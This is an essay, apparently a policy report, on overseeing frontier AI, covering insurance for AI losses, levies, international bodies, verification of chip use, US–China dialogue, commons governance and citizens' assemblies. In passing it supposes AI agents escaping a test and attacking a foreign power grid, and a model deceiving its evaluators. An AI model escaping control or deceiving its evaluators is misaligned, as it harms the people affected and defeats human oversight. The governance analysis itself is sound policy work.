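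Insurers that have noticed the risk are starting to withdraw cover. Standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies became available in January 2026. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers have filed for AI exclusions, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim over the "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover merely because a plaintiff alleged that AI was used. Some insurers may never apply their exclusions. AIG, for example, obtained permission but has no current plans to use it. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), written for insurance brokers, reports that by November exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, and that most businesses had not checked theirs.

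AI developers cannot buy nearly enough insurance. OpenAI has secured up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, though Semafor notes that sources dispute the figure. Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors was five times as large, at $1.5 billion, and Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover it. In October, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of the insurance market (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

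Insurers lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are, but a bigger obstacle is that the losses could all occur at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in any year. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million every year and very rarely more than $130 million. If all 10,000 businesses rely on the same model and claim only when it fails, the insurer pays nothing in most years but $10 billion in a year when it fails. The real market has some of this concentration, with three companies supplying the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues.

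Two prominent scholars of insurance law, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, argued in May that fears about AI's insurability would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", because insurers are already paying some claims and a specialist market will develop as it did for cyberattacks. Some people in the industry dismiss the warnings as a sales campaign for new AI policies. They have a point, since AIUC sells such policies. But the specialist market that exists now pays at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. That may be enough for a business whose chatbot gives bad advice, but it is far too little for a frontier developer. Abraham and Sharkey's argument may therefore hold for most companies but not for the few that matter most for catastrophic risk.

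### A mutual insurer or a state backstop

A developer that cannot buy insurance can insure itself through a captive, a subsidiary it owns and funds. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered this. A captive sets money aside for claims, but it brings in no outside money or inspector. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore proposes that government require developers to insure against catastrophes and forbid them to rely on a captive alone.

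The requirement would push developers towards a mutual, a not-for-profit insurer owned by its customers. Trout and colleagues set out how one might work for AI. The members would insure one another, agree on good practice and jointly pay for safety research that each would otherwise leave to the others. Because a careless member would put its rivals' money at risk, the rivals would have a reason to demand inspections. Nuclear operators already have such a mutual for damage to their own plants. Cristian Trout, the lead author of both works, is employed by AIUC, so he has a commercial interest in more AI insurance. The proposal might still be a good one, but AI companies would have to let a body partly owned by their competitors closely inspect their work.

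A mutual would still be too small to cover the largest disasters. If five members each paid in $1 billion a year for ten years and never claimed, the fund would hold $50 billion, enough to cover 5% of a trillion-dollar disaster. Investors could supply more through catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but lose some or all of their value if a specified disaster happens. These bonds are expensive and make up only about 0.5% of the market for cyber insurance. Residual liability could also help, by making the rest of the industry pay whatever a bankrupt developer still owes. It resembles the second layer of nuclear coverage, except that the charge comes from a court judgment and need not have a cap.

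Only a state has enough money to cover losses beyond that. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew cover for terrorism, which halted construction projects, and Congress agreed to share future losses. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar backstop for AI in which developers and insurers pay first, with the amounts to be set only once better data on incidents exist. Trout and colleagues add that a government could ask for something in return for its promise to pay, such as stronger security or a contribution to the cost.

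The strongest argument for a formal backstop is that a government would probably rescue the victims of a catastrophe anyway, and without an agreement in advance, the industry gets that protection for free. But *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) describes a backstop as politically the hardest option in the near term, since no AI disaster has yet forced governments and insurers to act.

### Levies and the windfall clause

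Weil acknowledges that liability does little to fund public goods such as safety research, and he suggests prizes and subsidies for them. A levy on developers is one way to pay for the prizes and subsidies.

American drug companies already pay fees that fund much of the government's review of new medicines. A tax on each dose of common childhood vaccines funds compensation for people injured by a vaccine, who do not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. An AI levy could similarly pay evaluators assigned by an agency from a central fund, as in the Gujarat experiment. It could also compensate people for harm that nobody can trace to one model.

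The charge could be based on revenue, computing power or risk. Revenue is easy to measure, but a charge based on it would miss a well-funded company with few sales, as the thresholds in the state laws do. Computing power is a better guide to who is building the most capable models, though a charge on it would apply to safety experiments as much as to any other use. A charge on risk would be ideal if anyone could set it properly, but two training runs of the same size may differ enormously in danger. Weil contrasts AI with climate change, where a government can tax each ton of carbon dioxide because the harm per ton is relatively clear.

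The windfall clause resembles a levy but is voluntary. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020 that AI companies promise in advance to give away a share of any extremely large profits, with the share rising as profits grow relative to world output. Companies may be willing to agree now because each thinks it unlikely that it will ever have to pay. The clause is meant to spread the benefits of a transformed economy, and it would be a poor way to fund oversight today. World output is over $110 trillion a year, so a threshold of 1% would be more than $1.1 trillion, and no company has ever earned a profit close to that. The most dangerous period might be over by the time the money arrived, and a company that rich might be hard to hold to its promise.

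The formula for a levy matters a great deal to the companies that pay it. For example, three developers might have to share a testing budget of $100 million a year. Developer A has the highest sales and careful safety practices. B does a lot of research but sells little. C earns good money from small, efficient models with weak safeguards.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $30 billion | $5 billion | $15 billion |
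| Share of the three companies' computing power | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Risk points from an independent assessor | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| **Charge by revenue** | $60 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| **Charge by computing power** | $50 million | $40 million | $10 million |
| **Charge by assessed risk** | $20 million | $30 million | $50 million |

A does best if they divide the bill by risk, B if they divide it by revenue and C if they divide it by computing power. Voting cannot settle the matter either, because whichever formula they adopt, two of the three would prefer the same alternative. A and C prefer computing power to revenue, A and B prefer risk to computing power, and B and C prefer revenue to risk. Each can also defend its favourite on principle. A can argue that the polluter should pay, B that the richest should and C that the biggest builder should. A legislature would probably have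 to impose a formula, and all three would lobby it.

Only the risk formula rewards C for becoming safer, but a badly designed version would also make its rivals pay more. If C improved its safeguards and its score fell from 5 points to 2.5, its share of the fixed budget would drop from $50 million to about $33 million. A's bill would rise from $20 million to about $27 million and B's from $30 million to $40 million, although their scores had not changed. The agency could avoid this by charging $10 million per point and letting the total vary. C would then save $25 million and the others would pay the same as before. But the testing fund would shrink to $75 million, and C would have a $25 million incentive to dispute its score with the assessor.

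## Oversight shared between countries

Levies, lawsuits and inspections reach only the developers over which a government has power. A country with a large market can also influence foreign companies that want to sell there. But if a company abroad lets anyone download a dangerous model, even a country with careful oversight faces the danger. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told a Security Council meeting on 23 September that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

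On this view, oversight must extend as far as the technology does. Some of it can remain national, since a country can check its hospitals' diagnostic tools without a treaty. The case for international oversight is strongest for restraint and for incidents that cross borders, such as AI agents in one country breaking into computers in another. Restraint is close to a weakest-link good, meaning that it depends largely on the least restrained country.

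### Four kinds of institution

Most proposals copy an existing body. Simon Chesterman proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2021 and discussed it again in an essay for Just Security. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a joint laboratory, which others have compared to CERN, the European particle physics centre. *Chips for Peace* (Cullen O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a club of countries led by the United States and its allies. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI, which resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

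| Model | AI version | Powers | Funding of the older body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel (IPCC) | The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Summarises the evidence for every government, but cannot order anything | Voluntary contributions from governments; the authors work unpaid |
| Inspectorate (IAEA) | Chesterman's International Artificial Intelligence Agency | Checks that states respect agreed "red lines" | Compulsory dues, based mainly on national income |
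| Joint laboratory (CERN) | MAGIC | Builds the most advanced AI, while its members forbid anyone else to | Compulsory dues, based on national income |
| Club | Chips for Peace | Members regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI and keep key technology from outsiders | No single older body; each member would pay for its own regulators |

Governments can agree on a panel fairly easily because it has no authority over anyone. Its weakness is that it depends on what companies publish. A panel that read only public papers would have missed most of the best evidence METR got from inside Anthropic.

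The IAEA rests on a bargain in which states get help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for promising not to build nuclear weapons. Chesterman would offer states a similar bargain on AI, with bans on weaponised or uncontainable systems. He acknowledges several difficulties. Nuclear weapons require particular materials, cost a lot and are hard to hide, and none of this is reliably true of dangerous AI. International organisations rarely give companies a seat, although companies dominate AI. Governments also negotiated the IAEA while the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were still being felt.

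The IAEA is also an imperfect model because it does most of its inspecting in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open. An AI inspectorate would have to do most of its work in the United States and China, the AI equivalents of those nuclear powers.

CERN has no commercial rivals, because no company wants to build a giant particle accelerator. A joint AI laboratory would compete with companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated in 2025 that a "CERN for AI" would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, which might not be enough to keep up. MAGIC would ban such competition, but governments that could enforce the ban would already have solved the hardest part of oversight. MAGIC would also put the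 most powerful AI in one place, where somebody might steal it or seize control of it.

A club can start with a few willing countries, but those that stay outside can weaken it. Excluding China would encourage it to build its own supply of chips and give it no reason to follow the club's rules. The Chinese government's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI.

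### What governments have built so far

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel in August 2025, together with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every country. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, says the panel gives all countries the same evidence and the dialogue gives each of them a voice (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

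Several governments also have institutes that test advanced models. In November 2024 ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, formed a network of these institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The institutes run joint tests and compare testing methods, which are a best-effort good. But the network cannot inspect a company, and China was not a founding member.

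The United States and China have begun to deal with each other directly on AI. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed a system of alerts about AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports. At the end of President Xi's visit to Washington that week, the two governments announced a "communication channel" and a regular dialogue. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "SI" (super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI) where China's State Council wrote "AI".

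A hotline is most useful when both sides want the same thing. If American AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese power grid, China might mistake the accident for an act of war, and a prompt warning could prevent retaliation. But the warning would reveal an embarrassing failure and something about the model's abilities, so a government might delay it. The United States and China need to agree in advance on what they must report. As of 17 November, they had not said publicly which incidents would trigger an alert, who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

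Companies and governments signed a broader text on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by President Macron of France. The first list of signatories to the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security had six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026)). A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but no longer the Japanese company Sakana AI. The main promises are:

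- a common framework for testing frontier models, with results published in a standard format unless they are sensitive
- disclosure by developers of their models' abilities, limitations and known risks
- mechanisms for shutting down models under a developer's control, including during training and internal use
- faster sharing of information about serious incidents
- safe channels for whistleblowers, which governments would provide.

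Developers that signed the Paris Call, a declaration backed by Macron, agreed to support outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration sets no common limit on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion.

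Some governments want a permanent institution. In September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks UN members to explore creating a body that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The signatories included Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, but again not the United States or China.

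On 23 November, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). A year is very little time, given that the IAEA opened in 1957, more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

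### Dividing the bill between states

Any shared institution needs a rule for dividing its costs. States usually argue for charges based on ability to pay, contribution to the risk, or benefit received. These three approaches would divide the cost of a $500 million-a-year AI inspectorate very differently.

| Rule | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to pay (the UN's scale for its regular budget) | $110 million | $100 million | $6 million |
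| Contribution to the risk (share of the world's AI supercomputing power in 2025) | $375 million | $75 million | Part of the remaining $50 million |
| Benefit received (share of the world's population) | $20 million | $85 million | $90 million |

The computing shares are 2025 estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, which put the United States at about 75% and China at 15%. Charging by computing power follows the polluter-pays principle, but the United States would be unlikely to join a body if it had to pay three-quarters of the costs. Charging by population treats every life as equally worth protecting, but India would pay the most for a danger it did little to create. Ability to pay is the easiest rule to adopt because governments already use it at the UN.

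Restraint may be a larger burden than funding the inspectorate. If a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue delayed its main product by a month, it could lose about $4 billion, or eight times the inspectorate's annual budget. The United States and China would bear most such costs under any of the three rules. Poorer countries would give up less, but many want something in return for accepting rules that others wrote. Participants at the Barbados summit asked for regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power.

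### Why Montreal worked better than Kyoto

Two environmental treaties show how much the terms of membership matter. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited CFCs, ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every UN member eventually joined, and countries have phased out nearly all the chemicals it covers. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions. The United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew, and global emissions kept rising. Comparing the two in *Montreal versus Kyoto* (1999) and *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Scott Barrett argued that countries were better off inside the Montreal Protocol than outside it.

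Members of the Montreal Protocol banned trade in CFCs, and in certain products containing them, with countries that had not joined. A simplified example shows why such a ban can work. Suppose there are 101 equal countries. Each gains $0.4 billion a year from trade with each of the others, and obeying a treaty costs a country $10 billion. Members and non-members do not trade with each other.

| Other countries that have joined | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out |
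|---|---|---|
| 30 | $38 billion | $12 billion |
| 63 | $24.8 billion | $25.2 billion |
| 80 | $18 billion | $32 billion |

If a pollution agreement bans trade between members and outsiders, a country that joined 30 other members would pay $10 billion to comply and lose $28 billion in trade with the 70 outsiders, so it stays out. Once 63 others have joined, it does better by joining. Without the ban, it would save $10 billion by staying out, less any harm from its own pollution, however many others had joined. The ban therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

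An entry threshold helps countries reach the turning point. The Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it, so no country had to make sacrifices as one of only a few members. In the example, a threshold of 70 members would let a country sign early without risk. The Kyoto Protocol also took effect through a threshold, but it had no trade restrictions to give outsiders a reason to join. Its penalty for missing a target was a tougher target in the next period, which a country could escape by leaving, as Canada did.

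The Montreal Protocol also gave poorer members ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund that paid the additional cost of doing so. China and India joined only after governments had agreed to create the fund, which has since paid out more than $4 billion.

Countries could copy some of this for AI. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed an organisation that would certify countries whose AI rules met a common standard. Members would not import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, or export AI chips to those countries. The threat could work with few members, because a company in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips and one in the Netherlands makes the machines needed to print them. But customs officers would find it harder to stop AI models, which can be downloaded, than physical goods such as refrigerators.

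The United States already restricts chip sales to China for military and economic reasons. Restrictions that apply whatever China does give it no reason to change its conduct. To copy the Montreal Protocol, the United States would have to offer China more chips in exchange for accepting common safety rules, and Bessent's September proposal left that subject out. American officials might reasonably fear that China would take the chips and break the rules.

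An AI treaty would also need a high threshold for taking effect. On Epoch AI's estimates, if the threshold were two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, the United States could meet it alone. Only a threshold above 85% would guarantee that both the United States and China were members, and either could then block the treaty by refusing to join. A fund would be easier to set up. It could pay for chips and trained evaluators in poorer countries, on condition that those countries did not host developers avoiding the rules.

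Barrett attributed the Montreal Protocol's success only partly to its design. Companies could replace CFCs fairly cheaply, and a US government study found that cutting them would benefit the United States even if it acted alone. AI resembles the Montreal case in that only a small number of countries matter, but frontier AI has no cheap substitute, so restraint would be costly, as it was under the Kyoto Protocol.

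### Whether states could catch a cheat

A treaty that nobody can check may be worse than none, because only honest members slow down. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspectors, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. At the Security Council meeting in September, Amodei suggested "narrow agreements that all countries can support", such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such a ban would be easy to sign, but the Soviet case shows the risk of signing one without checks. Amodei also asked for a way to verify commitments.

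Chips are the most promising thing to check, because frontier training needs thousands of them in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, described a system for enforcing limits on training:

1. Governments keep a register of advanced chips and their owners.
2. Each chip occasionally saves a record of the model it is training.
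3. Developers keep a log of how they trained each model.
4. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, and repeat parts of the training to confirm that the log accounts for the records.

Inspectors could detect cheating by examining a small random sample of a country's registered chips. If a country had a million registered chips and secretly used 20,000 of them (2%) for a forbidden training run, a sample of 150 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 20,000 (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). But if the country had smuggled those chips in, they would not be on the register, and no sample drawn from it would include them. The country could also tamper with the records, and better methods may let developers train dangerous models with fewer chips. Verification is plausible, but the engineering is unfinished and governments have not yet tried a system like this on a rival's data centres.

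### Sovereignty

Even a reliable system would require governments to let foreigners inspect some of their most valuable technology. The American government has been the most openly hostile to this. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI.

Powerful states have accepted intrusive inspections when they wanted the same access in return. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each let up to 30 of the other's inspectors live beside a missile factory, and the arrangement lasted 13 years. However, the treaty abolished a class of missiles, so inspectors only had to look for banned missiles. AI inspectors would instead have to judge how companies used chips they were allowed to own.

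Certifying countries, as Trager and colleagues suggest, would intrude less. Each government would keep authority over its own companies, and outsiders would assess only its rules and how well it enforced them. Aviation already works somewhat like this. If a country's aviation authority fails to meet international standards, American regulators stop that country's airlines from adding flights to the United States. The Paris Call also leaves enforcement to national authorities. Governments accept this approach more easily, but a government that wants its own developers to win has a reason to certify them leniently.

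### Whether slowing down would let China lead

Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones. If the Americans halve their speed and the Chinese do not, the lead disappears in a year. If both halve their speed, the gap in ability stays the same and the lead becomes twelve months at the new pace. Losing the lead is therefore a strong objection to a long American slowdown but a much weaker one to a joint slowdown. Amodei, whose three-step plan ends with global coordination, says that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. But that also gives China a reason to refuse, since an agreement that froze the gap would leave it permanently behind.

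Chinese officials say they want cooperation. During his September visit, Xi said that AI must develop under human control (ChinaTechNews.com, *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry said that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade talks, and promised to "maintain close communication" (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). In November Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat chairing senior officials' meetings for the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, said that its members had reached consensus on AI and were focusing on using it safely and responsibly (Stan, *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China’s Chen Xu says*, 2026). China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai.

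These statements could reflect sincere concern, a wish to gain time, chips and influence, or both. None offers to admit foreign inspectors to Chinese laboratories, though the United States has not offered to admit them to its own either. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that mistrust remains an obstacle but experts see room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management. Each country can gain in these areas without trusting the other much.

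A limit on speed would require far more trust, so the two governments may do better to start with rules each can enforce at home. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?"), Gilad Abiri suggests discussing what developers must do before they release a system. China already requires security assessments for many public chatbots, although the assessments focus on political content. If both countries also required tests for cyberattack and biological weapons risks, they could compare methods without revealing how their models work.

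## A role for the public and for many overlapping bodies

Some people who write about AI governance think the public should help decide which risks to accept, because a few hundred officials would negotiate any AI treaty between the United States and China, while billions of people would live with the risks that remained. A related view is that polycentric governance, the political science term for governance by many independent, overlapping bodies, is safer than relying on a single regulator, which may be slow, mistaken or under the industry's influence. The two views support each other, since people whom one body ignores can turn to another.

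### Shared resources without a ruler

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture open to everyone. Each herder gains the full value of an extra cow but shares the damage from overgrazing with the others, so the herders keep adding cows until they ruin the pasture. Many readers concluded that only private ownership or government control could save such a resource.

Elinor Ostrom, who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, showed a third possibility. Fishers, farmers and villagers often decide together who may use a resource and how much each may take, and some of their arrangements have lasted for centuries. In Nepal, irrigation systems run by farmers tended to grow more rice, share water more fairly and stay in better repair than those run by the government. In laboratory experiments, people who could not talk to each other badly overused a shared resource, while groups that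 could talk and chose to set up their own penalties earned 90% of the best possible return. Ostrom also found many communities that had tried to cooperate and failed.

She first looked for specific rules that the successful communities had in common, but the rules varied too much, so she identified eight broader "design principles" instead. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies them to the resources that go into AI, such as data, computing power and test methods. The principles also suggest questions to ask about oversight.

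| Ostrom's principle | A question about AI oversight |
|---|---|
| 1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends | Which developers and models do the rules cover? |
| 2. Rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more contribute more | Do developers that create more risk pay more of the cost? |
| 3. Most people affected by the rules can help change them | Can patients, workers and other members of the public change the rules? |
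| 4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users | Do evaluators answer to the public or to the company they inspect? |
| 5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated violations | Is there a penalty between a warning and a ban? |
| 6. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | Where can someone challenge an AI system's refusal of a loan? |
| 7. Governments respect the community's right to make its own rules | May a state or a profession be stricter than national law requires? |
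| 8. Small bodies belong to larger ones that handle larger problems | Who deals with a danger that one hospital or one country cannot handle? |

### Where the comparison breaks down

A farmer can see that a neighbour has left a sluice gate open, and will meet that neighbour again next season. AI users are strangers scattered across the world, with new ones arriving every day, and they cannot watch one another or see inside a developer's laboratory. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, accepts that clear boundaries and layered organisation could carry over to shared computing power and AI models. But the principles that assume monitoring is easy carry over less well, because outsiders struggle to tell what a model is doing.

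Frontier developers are more like one of Ostrom's communities, since they are few and deal with one another repeatedly. However, fishers who empty a lake lose their own livelihood, while most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the industry. Developers might therefore govern themselves in a way that works well for them but badly for everyone else.

Penalties that start small are also risky here. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which, as in the two-developer game, a player gains 1 by cheating whatever the other player does, and the penalty grows with each offence. If the penalty is 0.4 for the first offence, 0.8 for the second and 1.2 for the third, a player who thinks only about the current round will cheat twice and then stop. This leniency may be reasonable for late paperwork, but it is a poor way to treat the release of a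 model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the first offence may do irreversible damage.

The principles fit smaller groups better. Twenty hospitals that use the same diagnostic tool could agree to share records of its errors and cut off any member that stopped contributing. They would know one another, and each could check whether the others had sent their records. Garrido-Merchán says the main problems for such arrangements include free-riding and the difficulty of working at a large scale.

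### Many overseers or one

Ostrom's early work was on city services. Reformers in the 1970s wanted to merge small American police departments into large ones to save money. Ostrom and her colleagues compared departments that served similar neighbourhoods and found no case where a large centralised department did better overall. But the most efficient cities had many departments patrolling and only a few organisations running crime laboratories and radio systems. AI oversight could follow the same pattern, with each hospital checking its own tools and a few well-equipped institutes testing frontier models.

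*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) argues for dividing oversight among developers, the organisations that use AI, regulators and courts, and the public, so that it does not depend on "a single fragile layer". If three overseers each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous flaw, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 2.7% (0.3³).

Overseers who rely on the same information are much less useful. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the developer's records conceal the flaw from all three. Otherwise, each overseer has a 12.5% chance of missing it. Each still misses the flaw 30% of the time, but the chance that all three miss it is now about 20%. A fourth overseer who reads the same records would hardly help, but an employee who knows that the records are wrong could help a great deal.

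Overlapping bodies can also leave gaps. Britain has many regulators that deal with some of the harms from AI, but nobody coordinates them. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a September report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concludes that people harmed by AI may therefore be unable to get redress, and calls for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. This is a serious criticism of leaving oversight to whichever bodies happen to exist. It does not apply to polycentric governance as Ostrom described it, because her eighth principle requires larger bodies to handle what smaller ones cannot.

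Duplicated work is a smaller problem, because agencies that want to know about the same accident can agree on one form and still judge the answers separately. Lovén raises the less obvious problem that adopting only half of a sensible combination of policies can be worse than adopting neither half. For example, if companies must publish their models but the public lacks the computing power to study them, only the owners of large data centres can audit them.

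Supporters of polycentric governance can point to ICANN, which has coordinated the internet's domain names since 1998. Governments, companies, technical experts and civil society all take part in making its rules, and it kept working after the United States gave up its supervisory role in 2016. *From Firms to Computation* treats ICANN as a success for Ostrom's principles. But ICANN had an easier task than AI overseers do, because nearly everyone wants an internet address to lead to the same place everywhere. Companies and countries agree much less on how fast AI should advance.

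### What polls show about the pace of AI

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll published in October 2026, found that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast. Only 8% said it was developing too slowly.

People also want things from AI that a slowdown might delay. In a late-2025 survey of nearly 52,000 Americans published by Anthropic (2026), 48% ranked curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI, though 64% feared that it would cause job losses. Anthropic has an interest in how the public sees its products, but the finding about job losses does not flatter them.

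Demand for regulation has surged, but polls give only broad indications of what people would think of particular proposals, as Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, an introduction to an interview with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang. Someone who says that AI is moving too fast has not chosen between a 60-day wait, a cap on computing power and a treaty with China, and most people have never had a reason to compare them.

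### Forty citizens in Switzerland

A citizens' assembly gives a small group of ordinary people the time to make such comparisons. The organisers choose members by lot, as courts choose jurors, and the members hear from experts before they debate and vote. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one that met in French-speaking Switzerland over two weekends in November 2025.

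The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen residents, of whom 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 volunteered. They drew 40 members by a weighted lottery, so that the group would roughly match the population in age, sex, education and political views. The members spent the first weekend learning about AI and identifying the main issues, and the second weekend choosing five issues and drafting proposals.

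The participants produced 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. In an exit survey, they rated the facilitators' neutrality 10.1 out of 11. On average, they reported a more favourable view of AI than before.

The organisers may have influenced the results more than the members realised. EPFL is a technical university that does AI research, and one of its professors gave the main introduction to the subject. One of the proposals was lasting public funding for AI research at institutions including EPFL. A government that wants an assembly's advice on restricting AI should choose an organiser with less at stake.

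Members of a citizens' assembly can judge how much risk is worth accepting for an earlier cure for cancer at least as legitimately as a company's board can. A common objection is that the public lacks the expertise to oversee AI. Forty assembly members cannot learn in four days to judge whether a model is deceiving its evaluators, and nobody should ask them to. Experts should estimate how likely a disaster is, but their training does not equip them to judge whether the benefit is worth the risk. Because assembly members depend on the experts' estimates, they need to hear from experts who disagree with one another.

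The objection that governments can ignore the results is harder to answer. The Swiss proposals are only a "working basis" for discussion, and nobody has a duty to act on them. The Belgian Federal Government organised a similar panel over three weekends in 2024, as part of its presidency of the European Union. In France, President Macron promised in 2019 to pass on the climate convention's proposals "without filter", but his government later weakened or dropped many of them.

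Ireland has a better record. In 2017 an assembly there recommended legalising abortion, the government held a referendum the next year, and voters agreed. An Irish parliamentary committee has asked twice for an assembly on AI, most recently in June, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants community assemblies to have a place in international negotiations too. A body that commissions an assembly could at least promise in advance to answer every proposal in public by a fixed date. It could still reject a proposal, but voters could judge its reasons.

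### Letting the public write a model's principles

AI companies have consulted the public more directly about how their models should behave. Anthropic trains its models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to ask roughly 1,000 Americans for principles of their own. Participants cast about 38,000 votes on more than 1,100 statements through Polis, an online platform where people can vote on short statements and add new ones (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023).

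In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) turned the statements with the most public support into a constitution, trained a model on it, and compared that model with one trained on Anthropic's principles. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on its tasks. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. This is good evidence that a company can use public input without making its model less capable.

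The effect on Anthropic's products was much smaller. In 2024 the company added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude models. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a similar effort, a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide about the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI made some changes where they did not. In both cases the company decided which answers to adopt and chose the questions, which did not include whether it should build a more powerful model at all.

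### Whistleblowers and open incident reports

A company cannot so easily control what the public learns from its employees. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the federal securities regulator. In health care, where whistleblowers can often collect a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41%. As with fraud, insiders know things about a dangerous model that inspectors do not, although the two cases differ in other ways.

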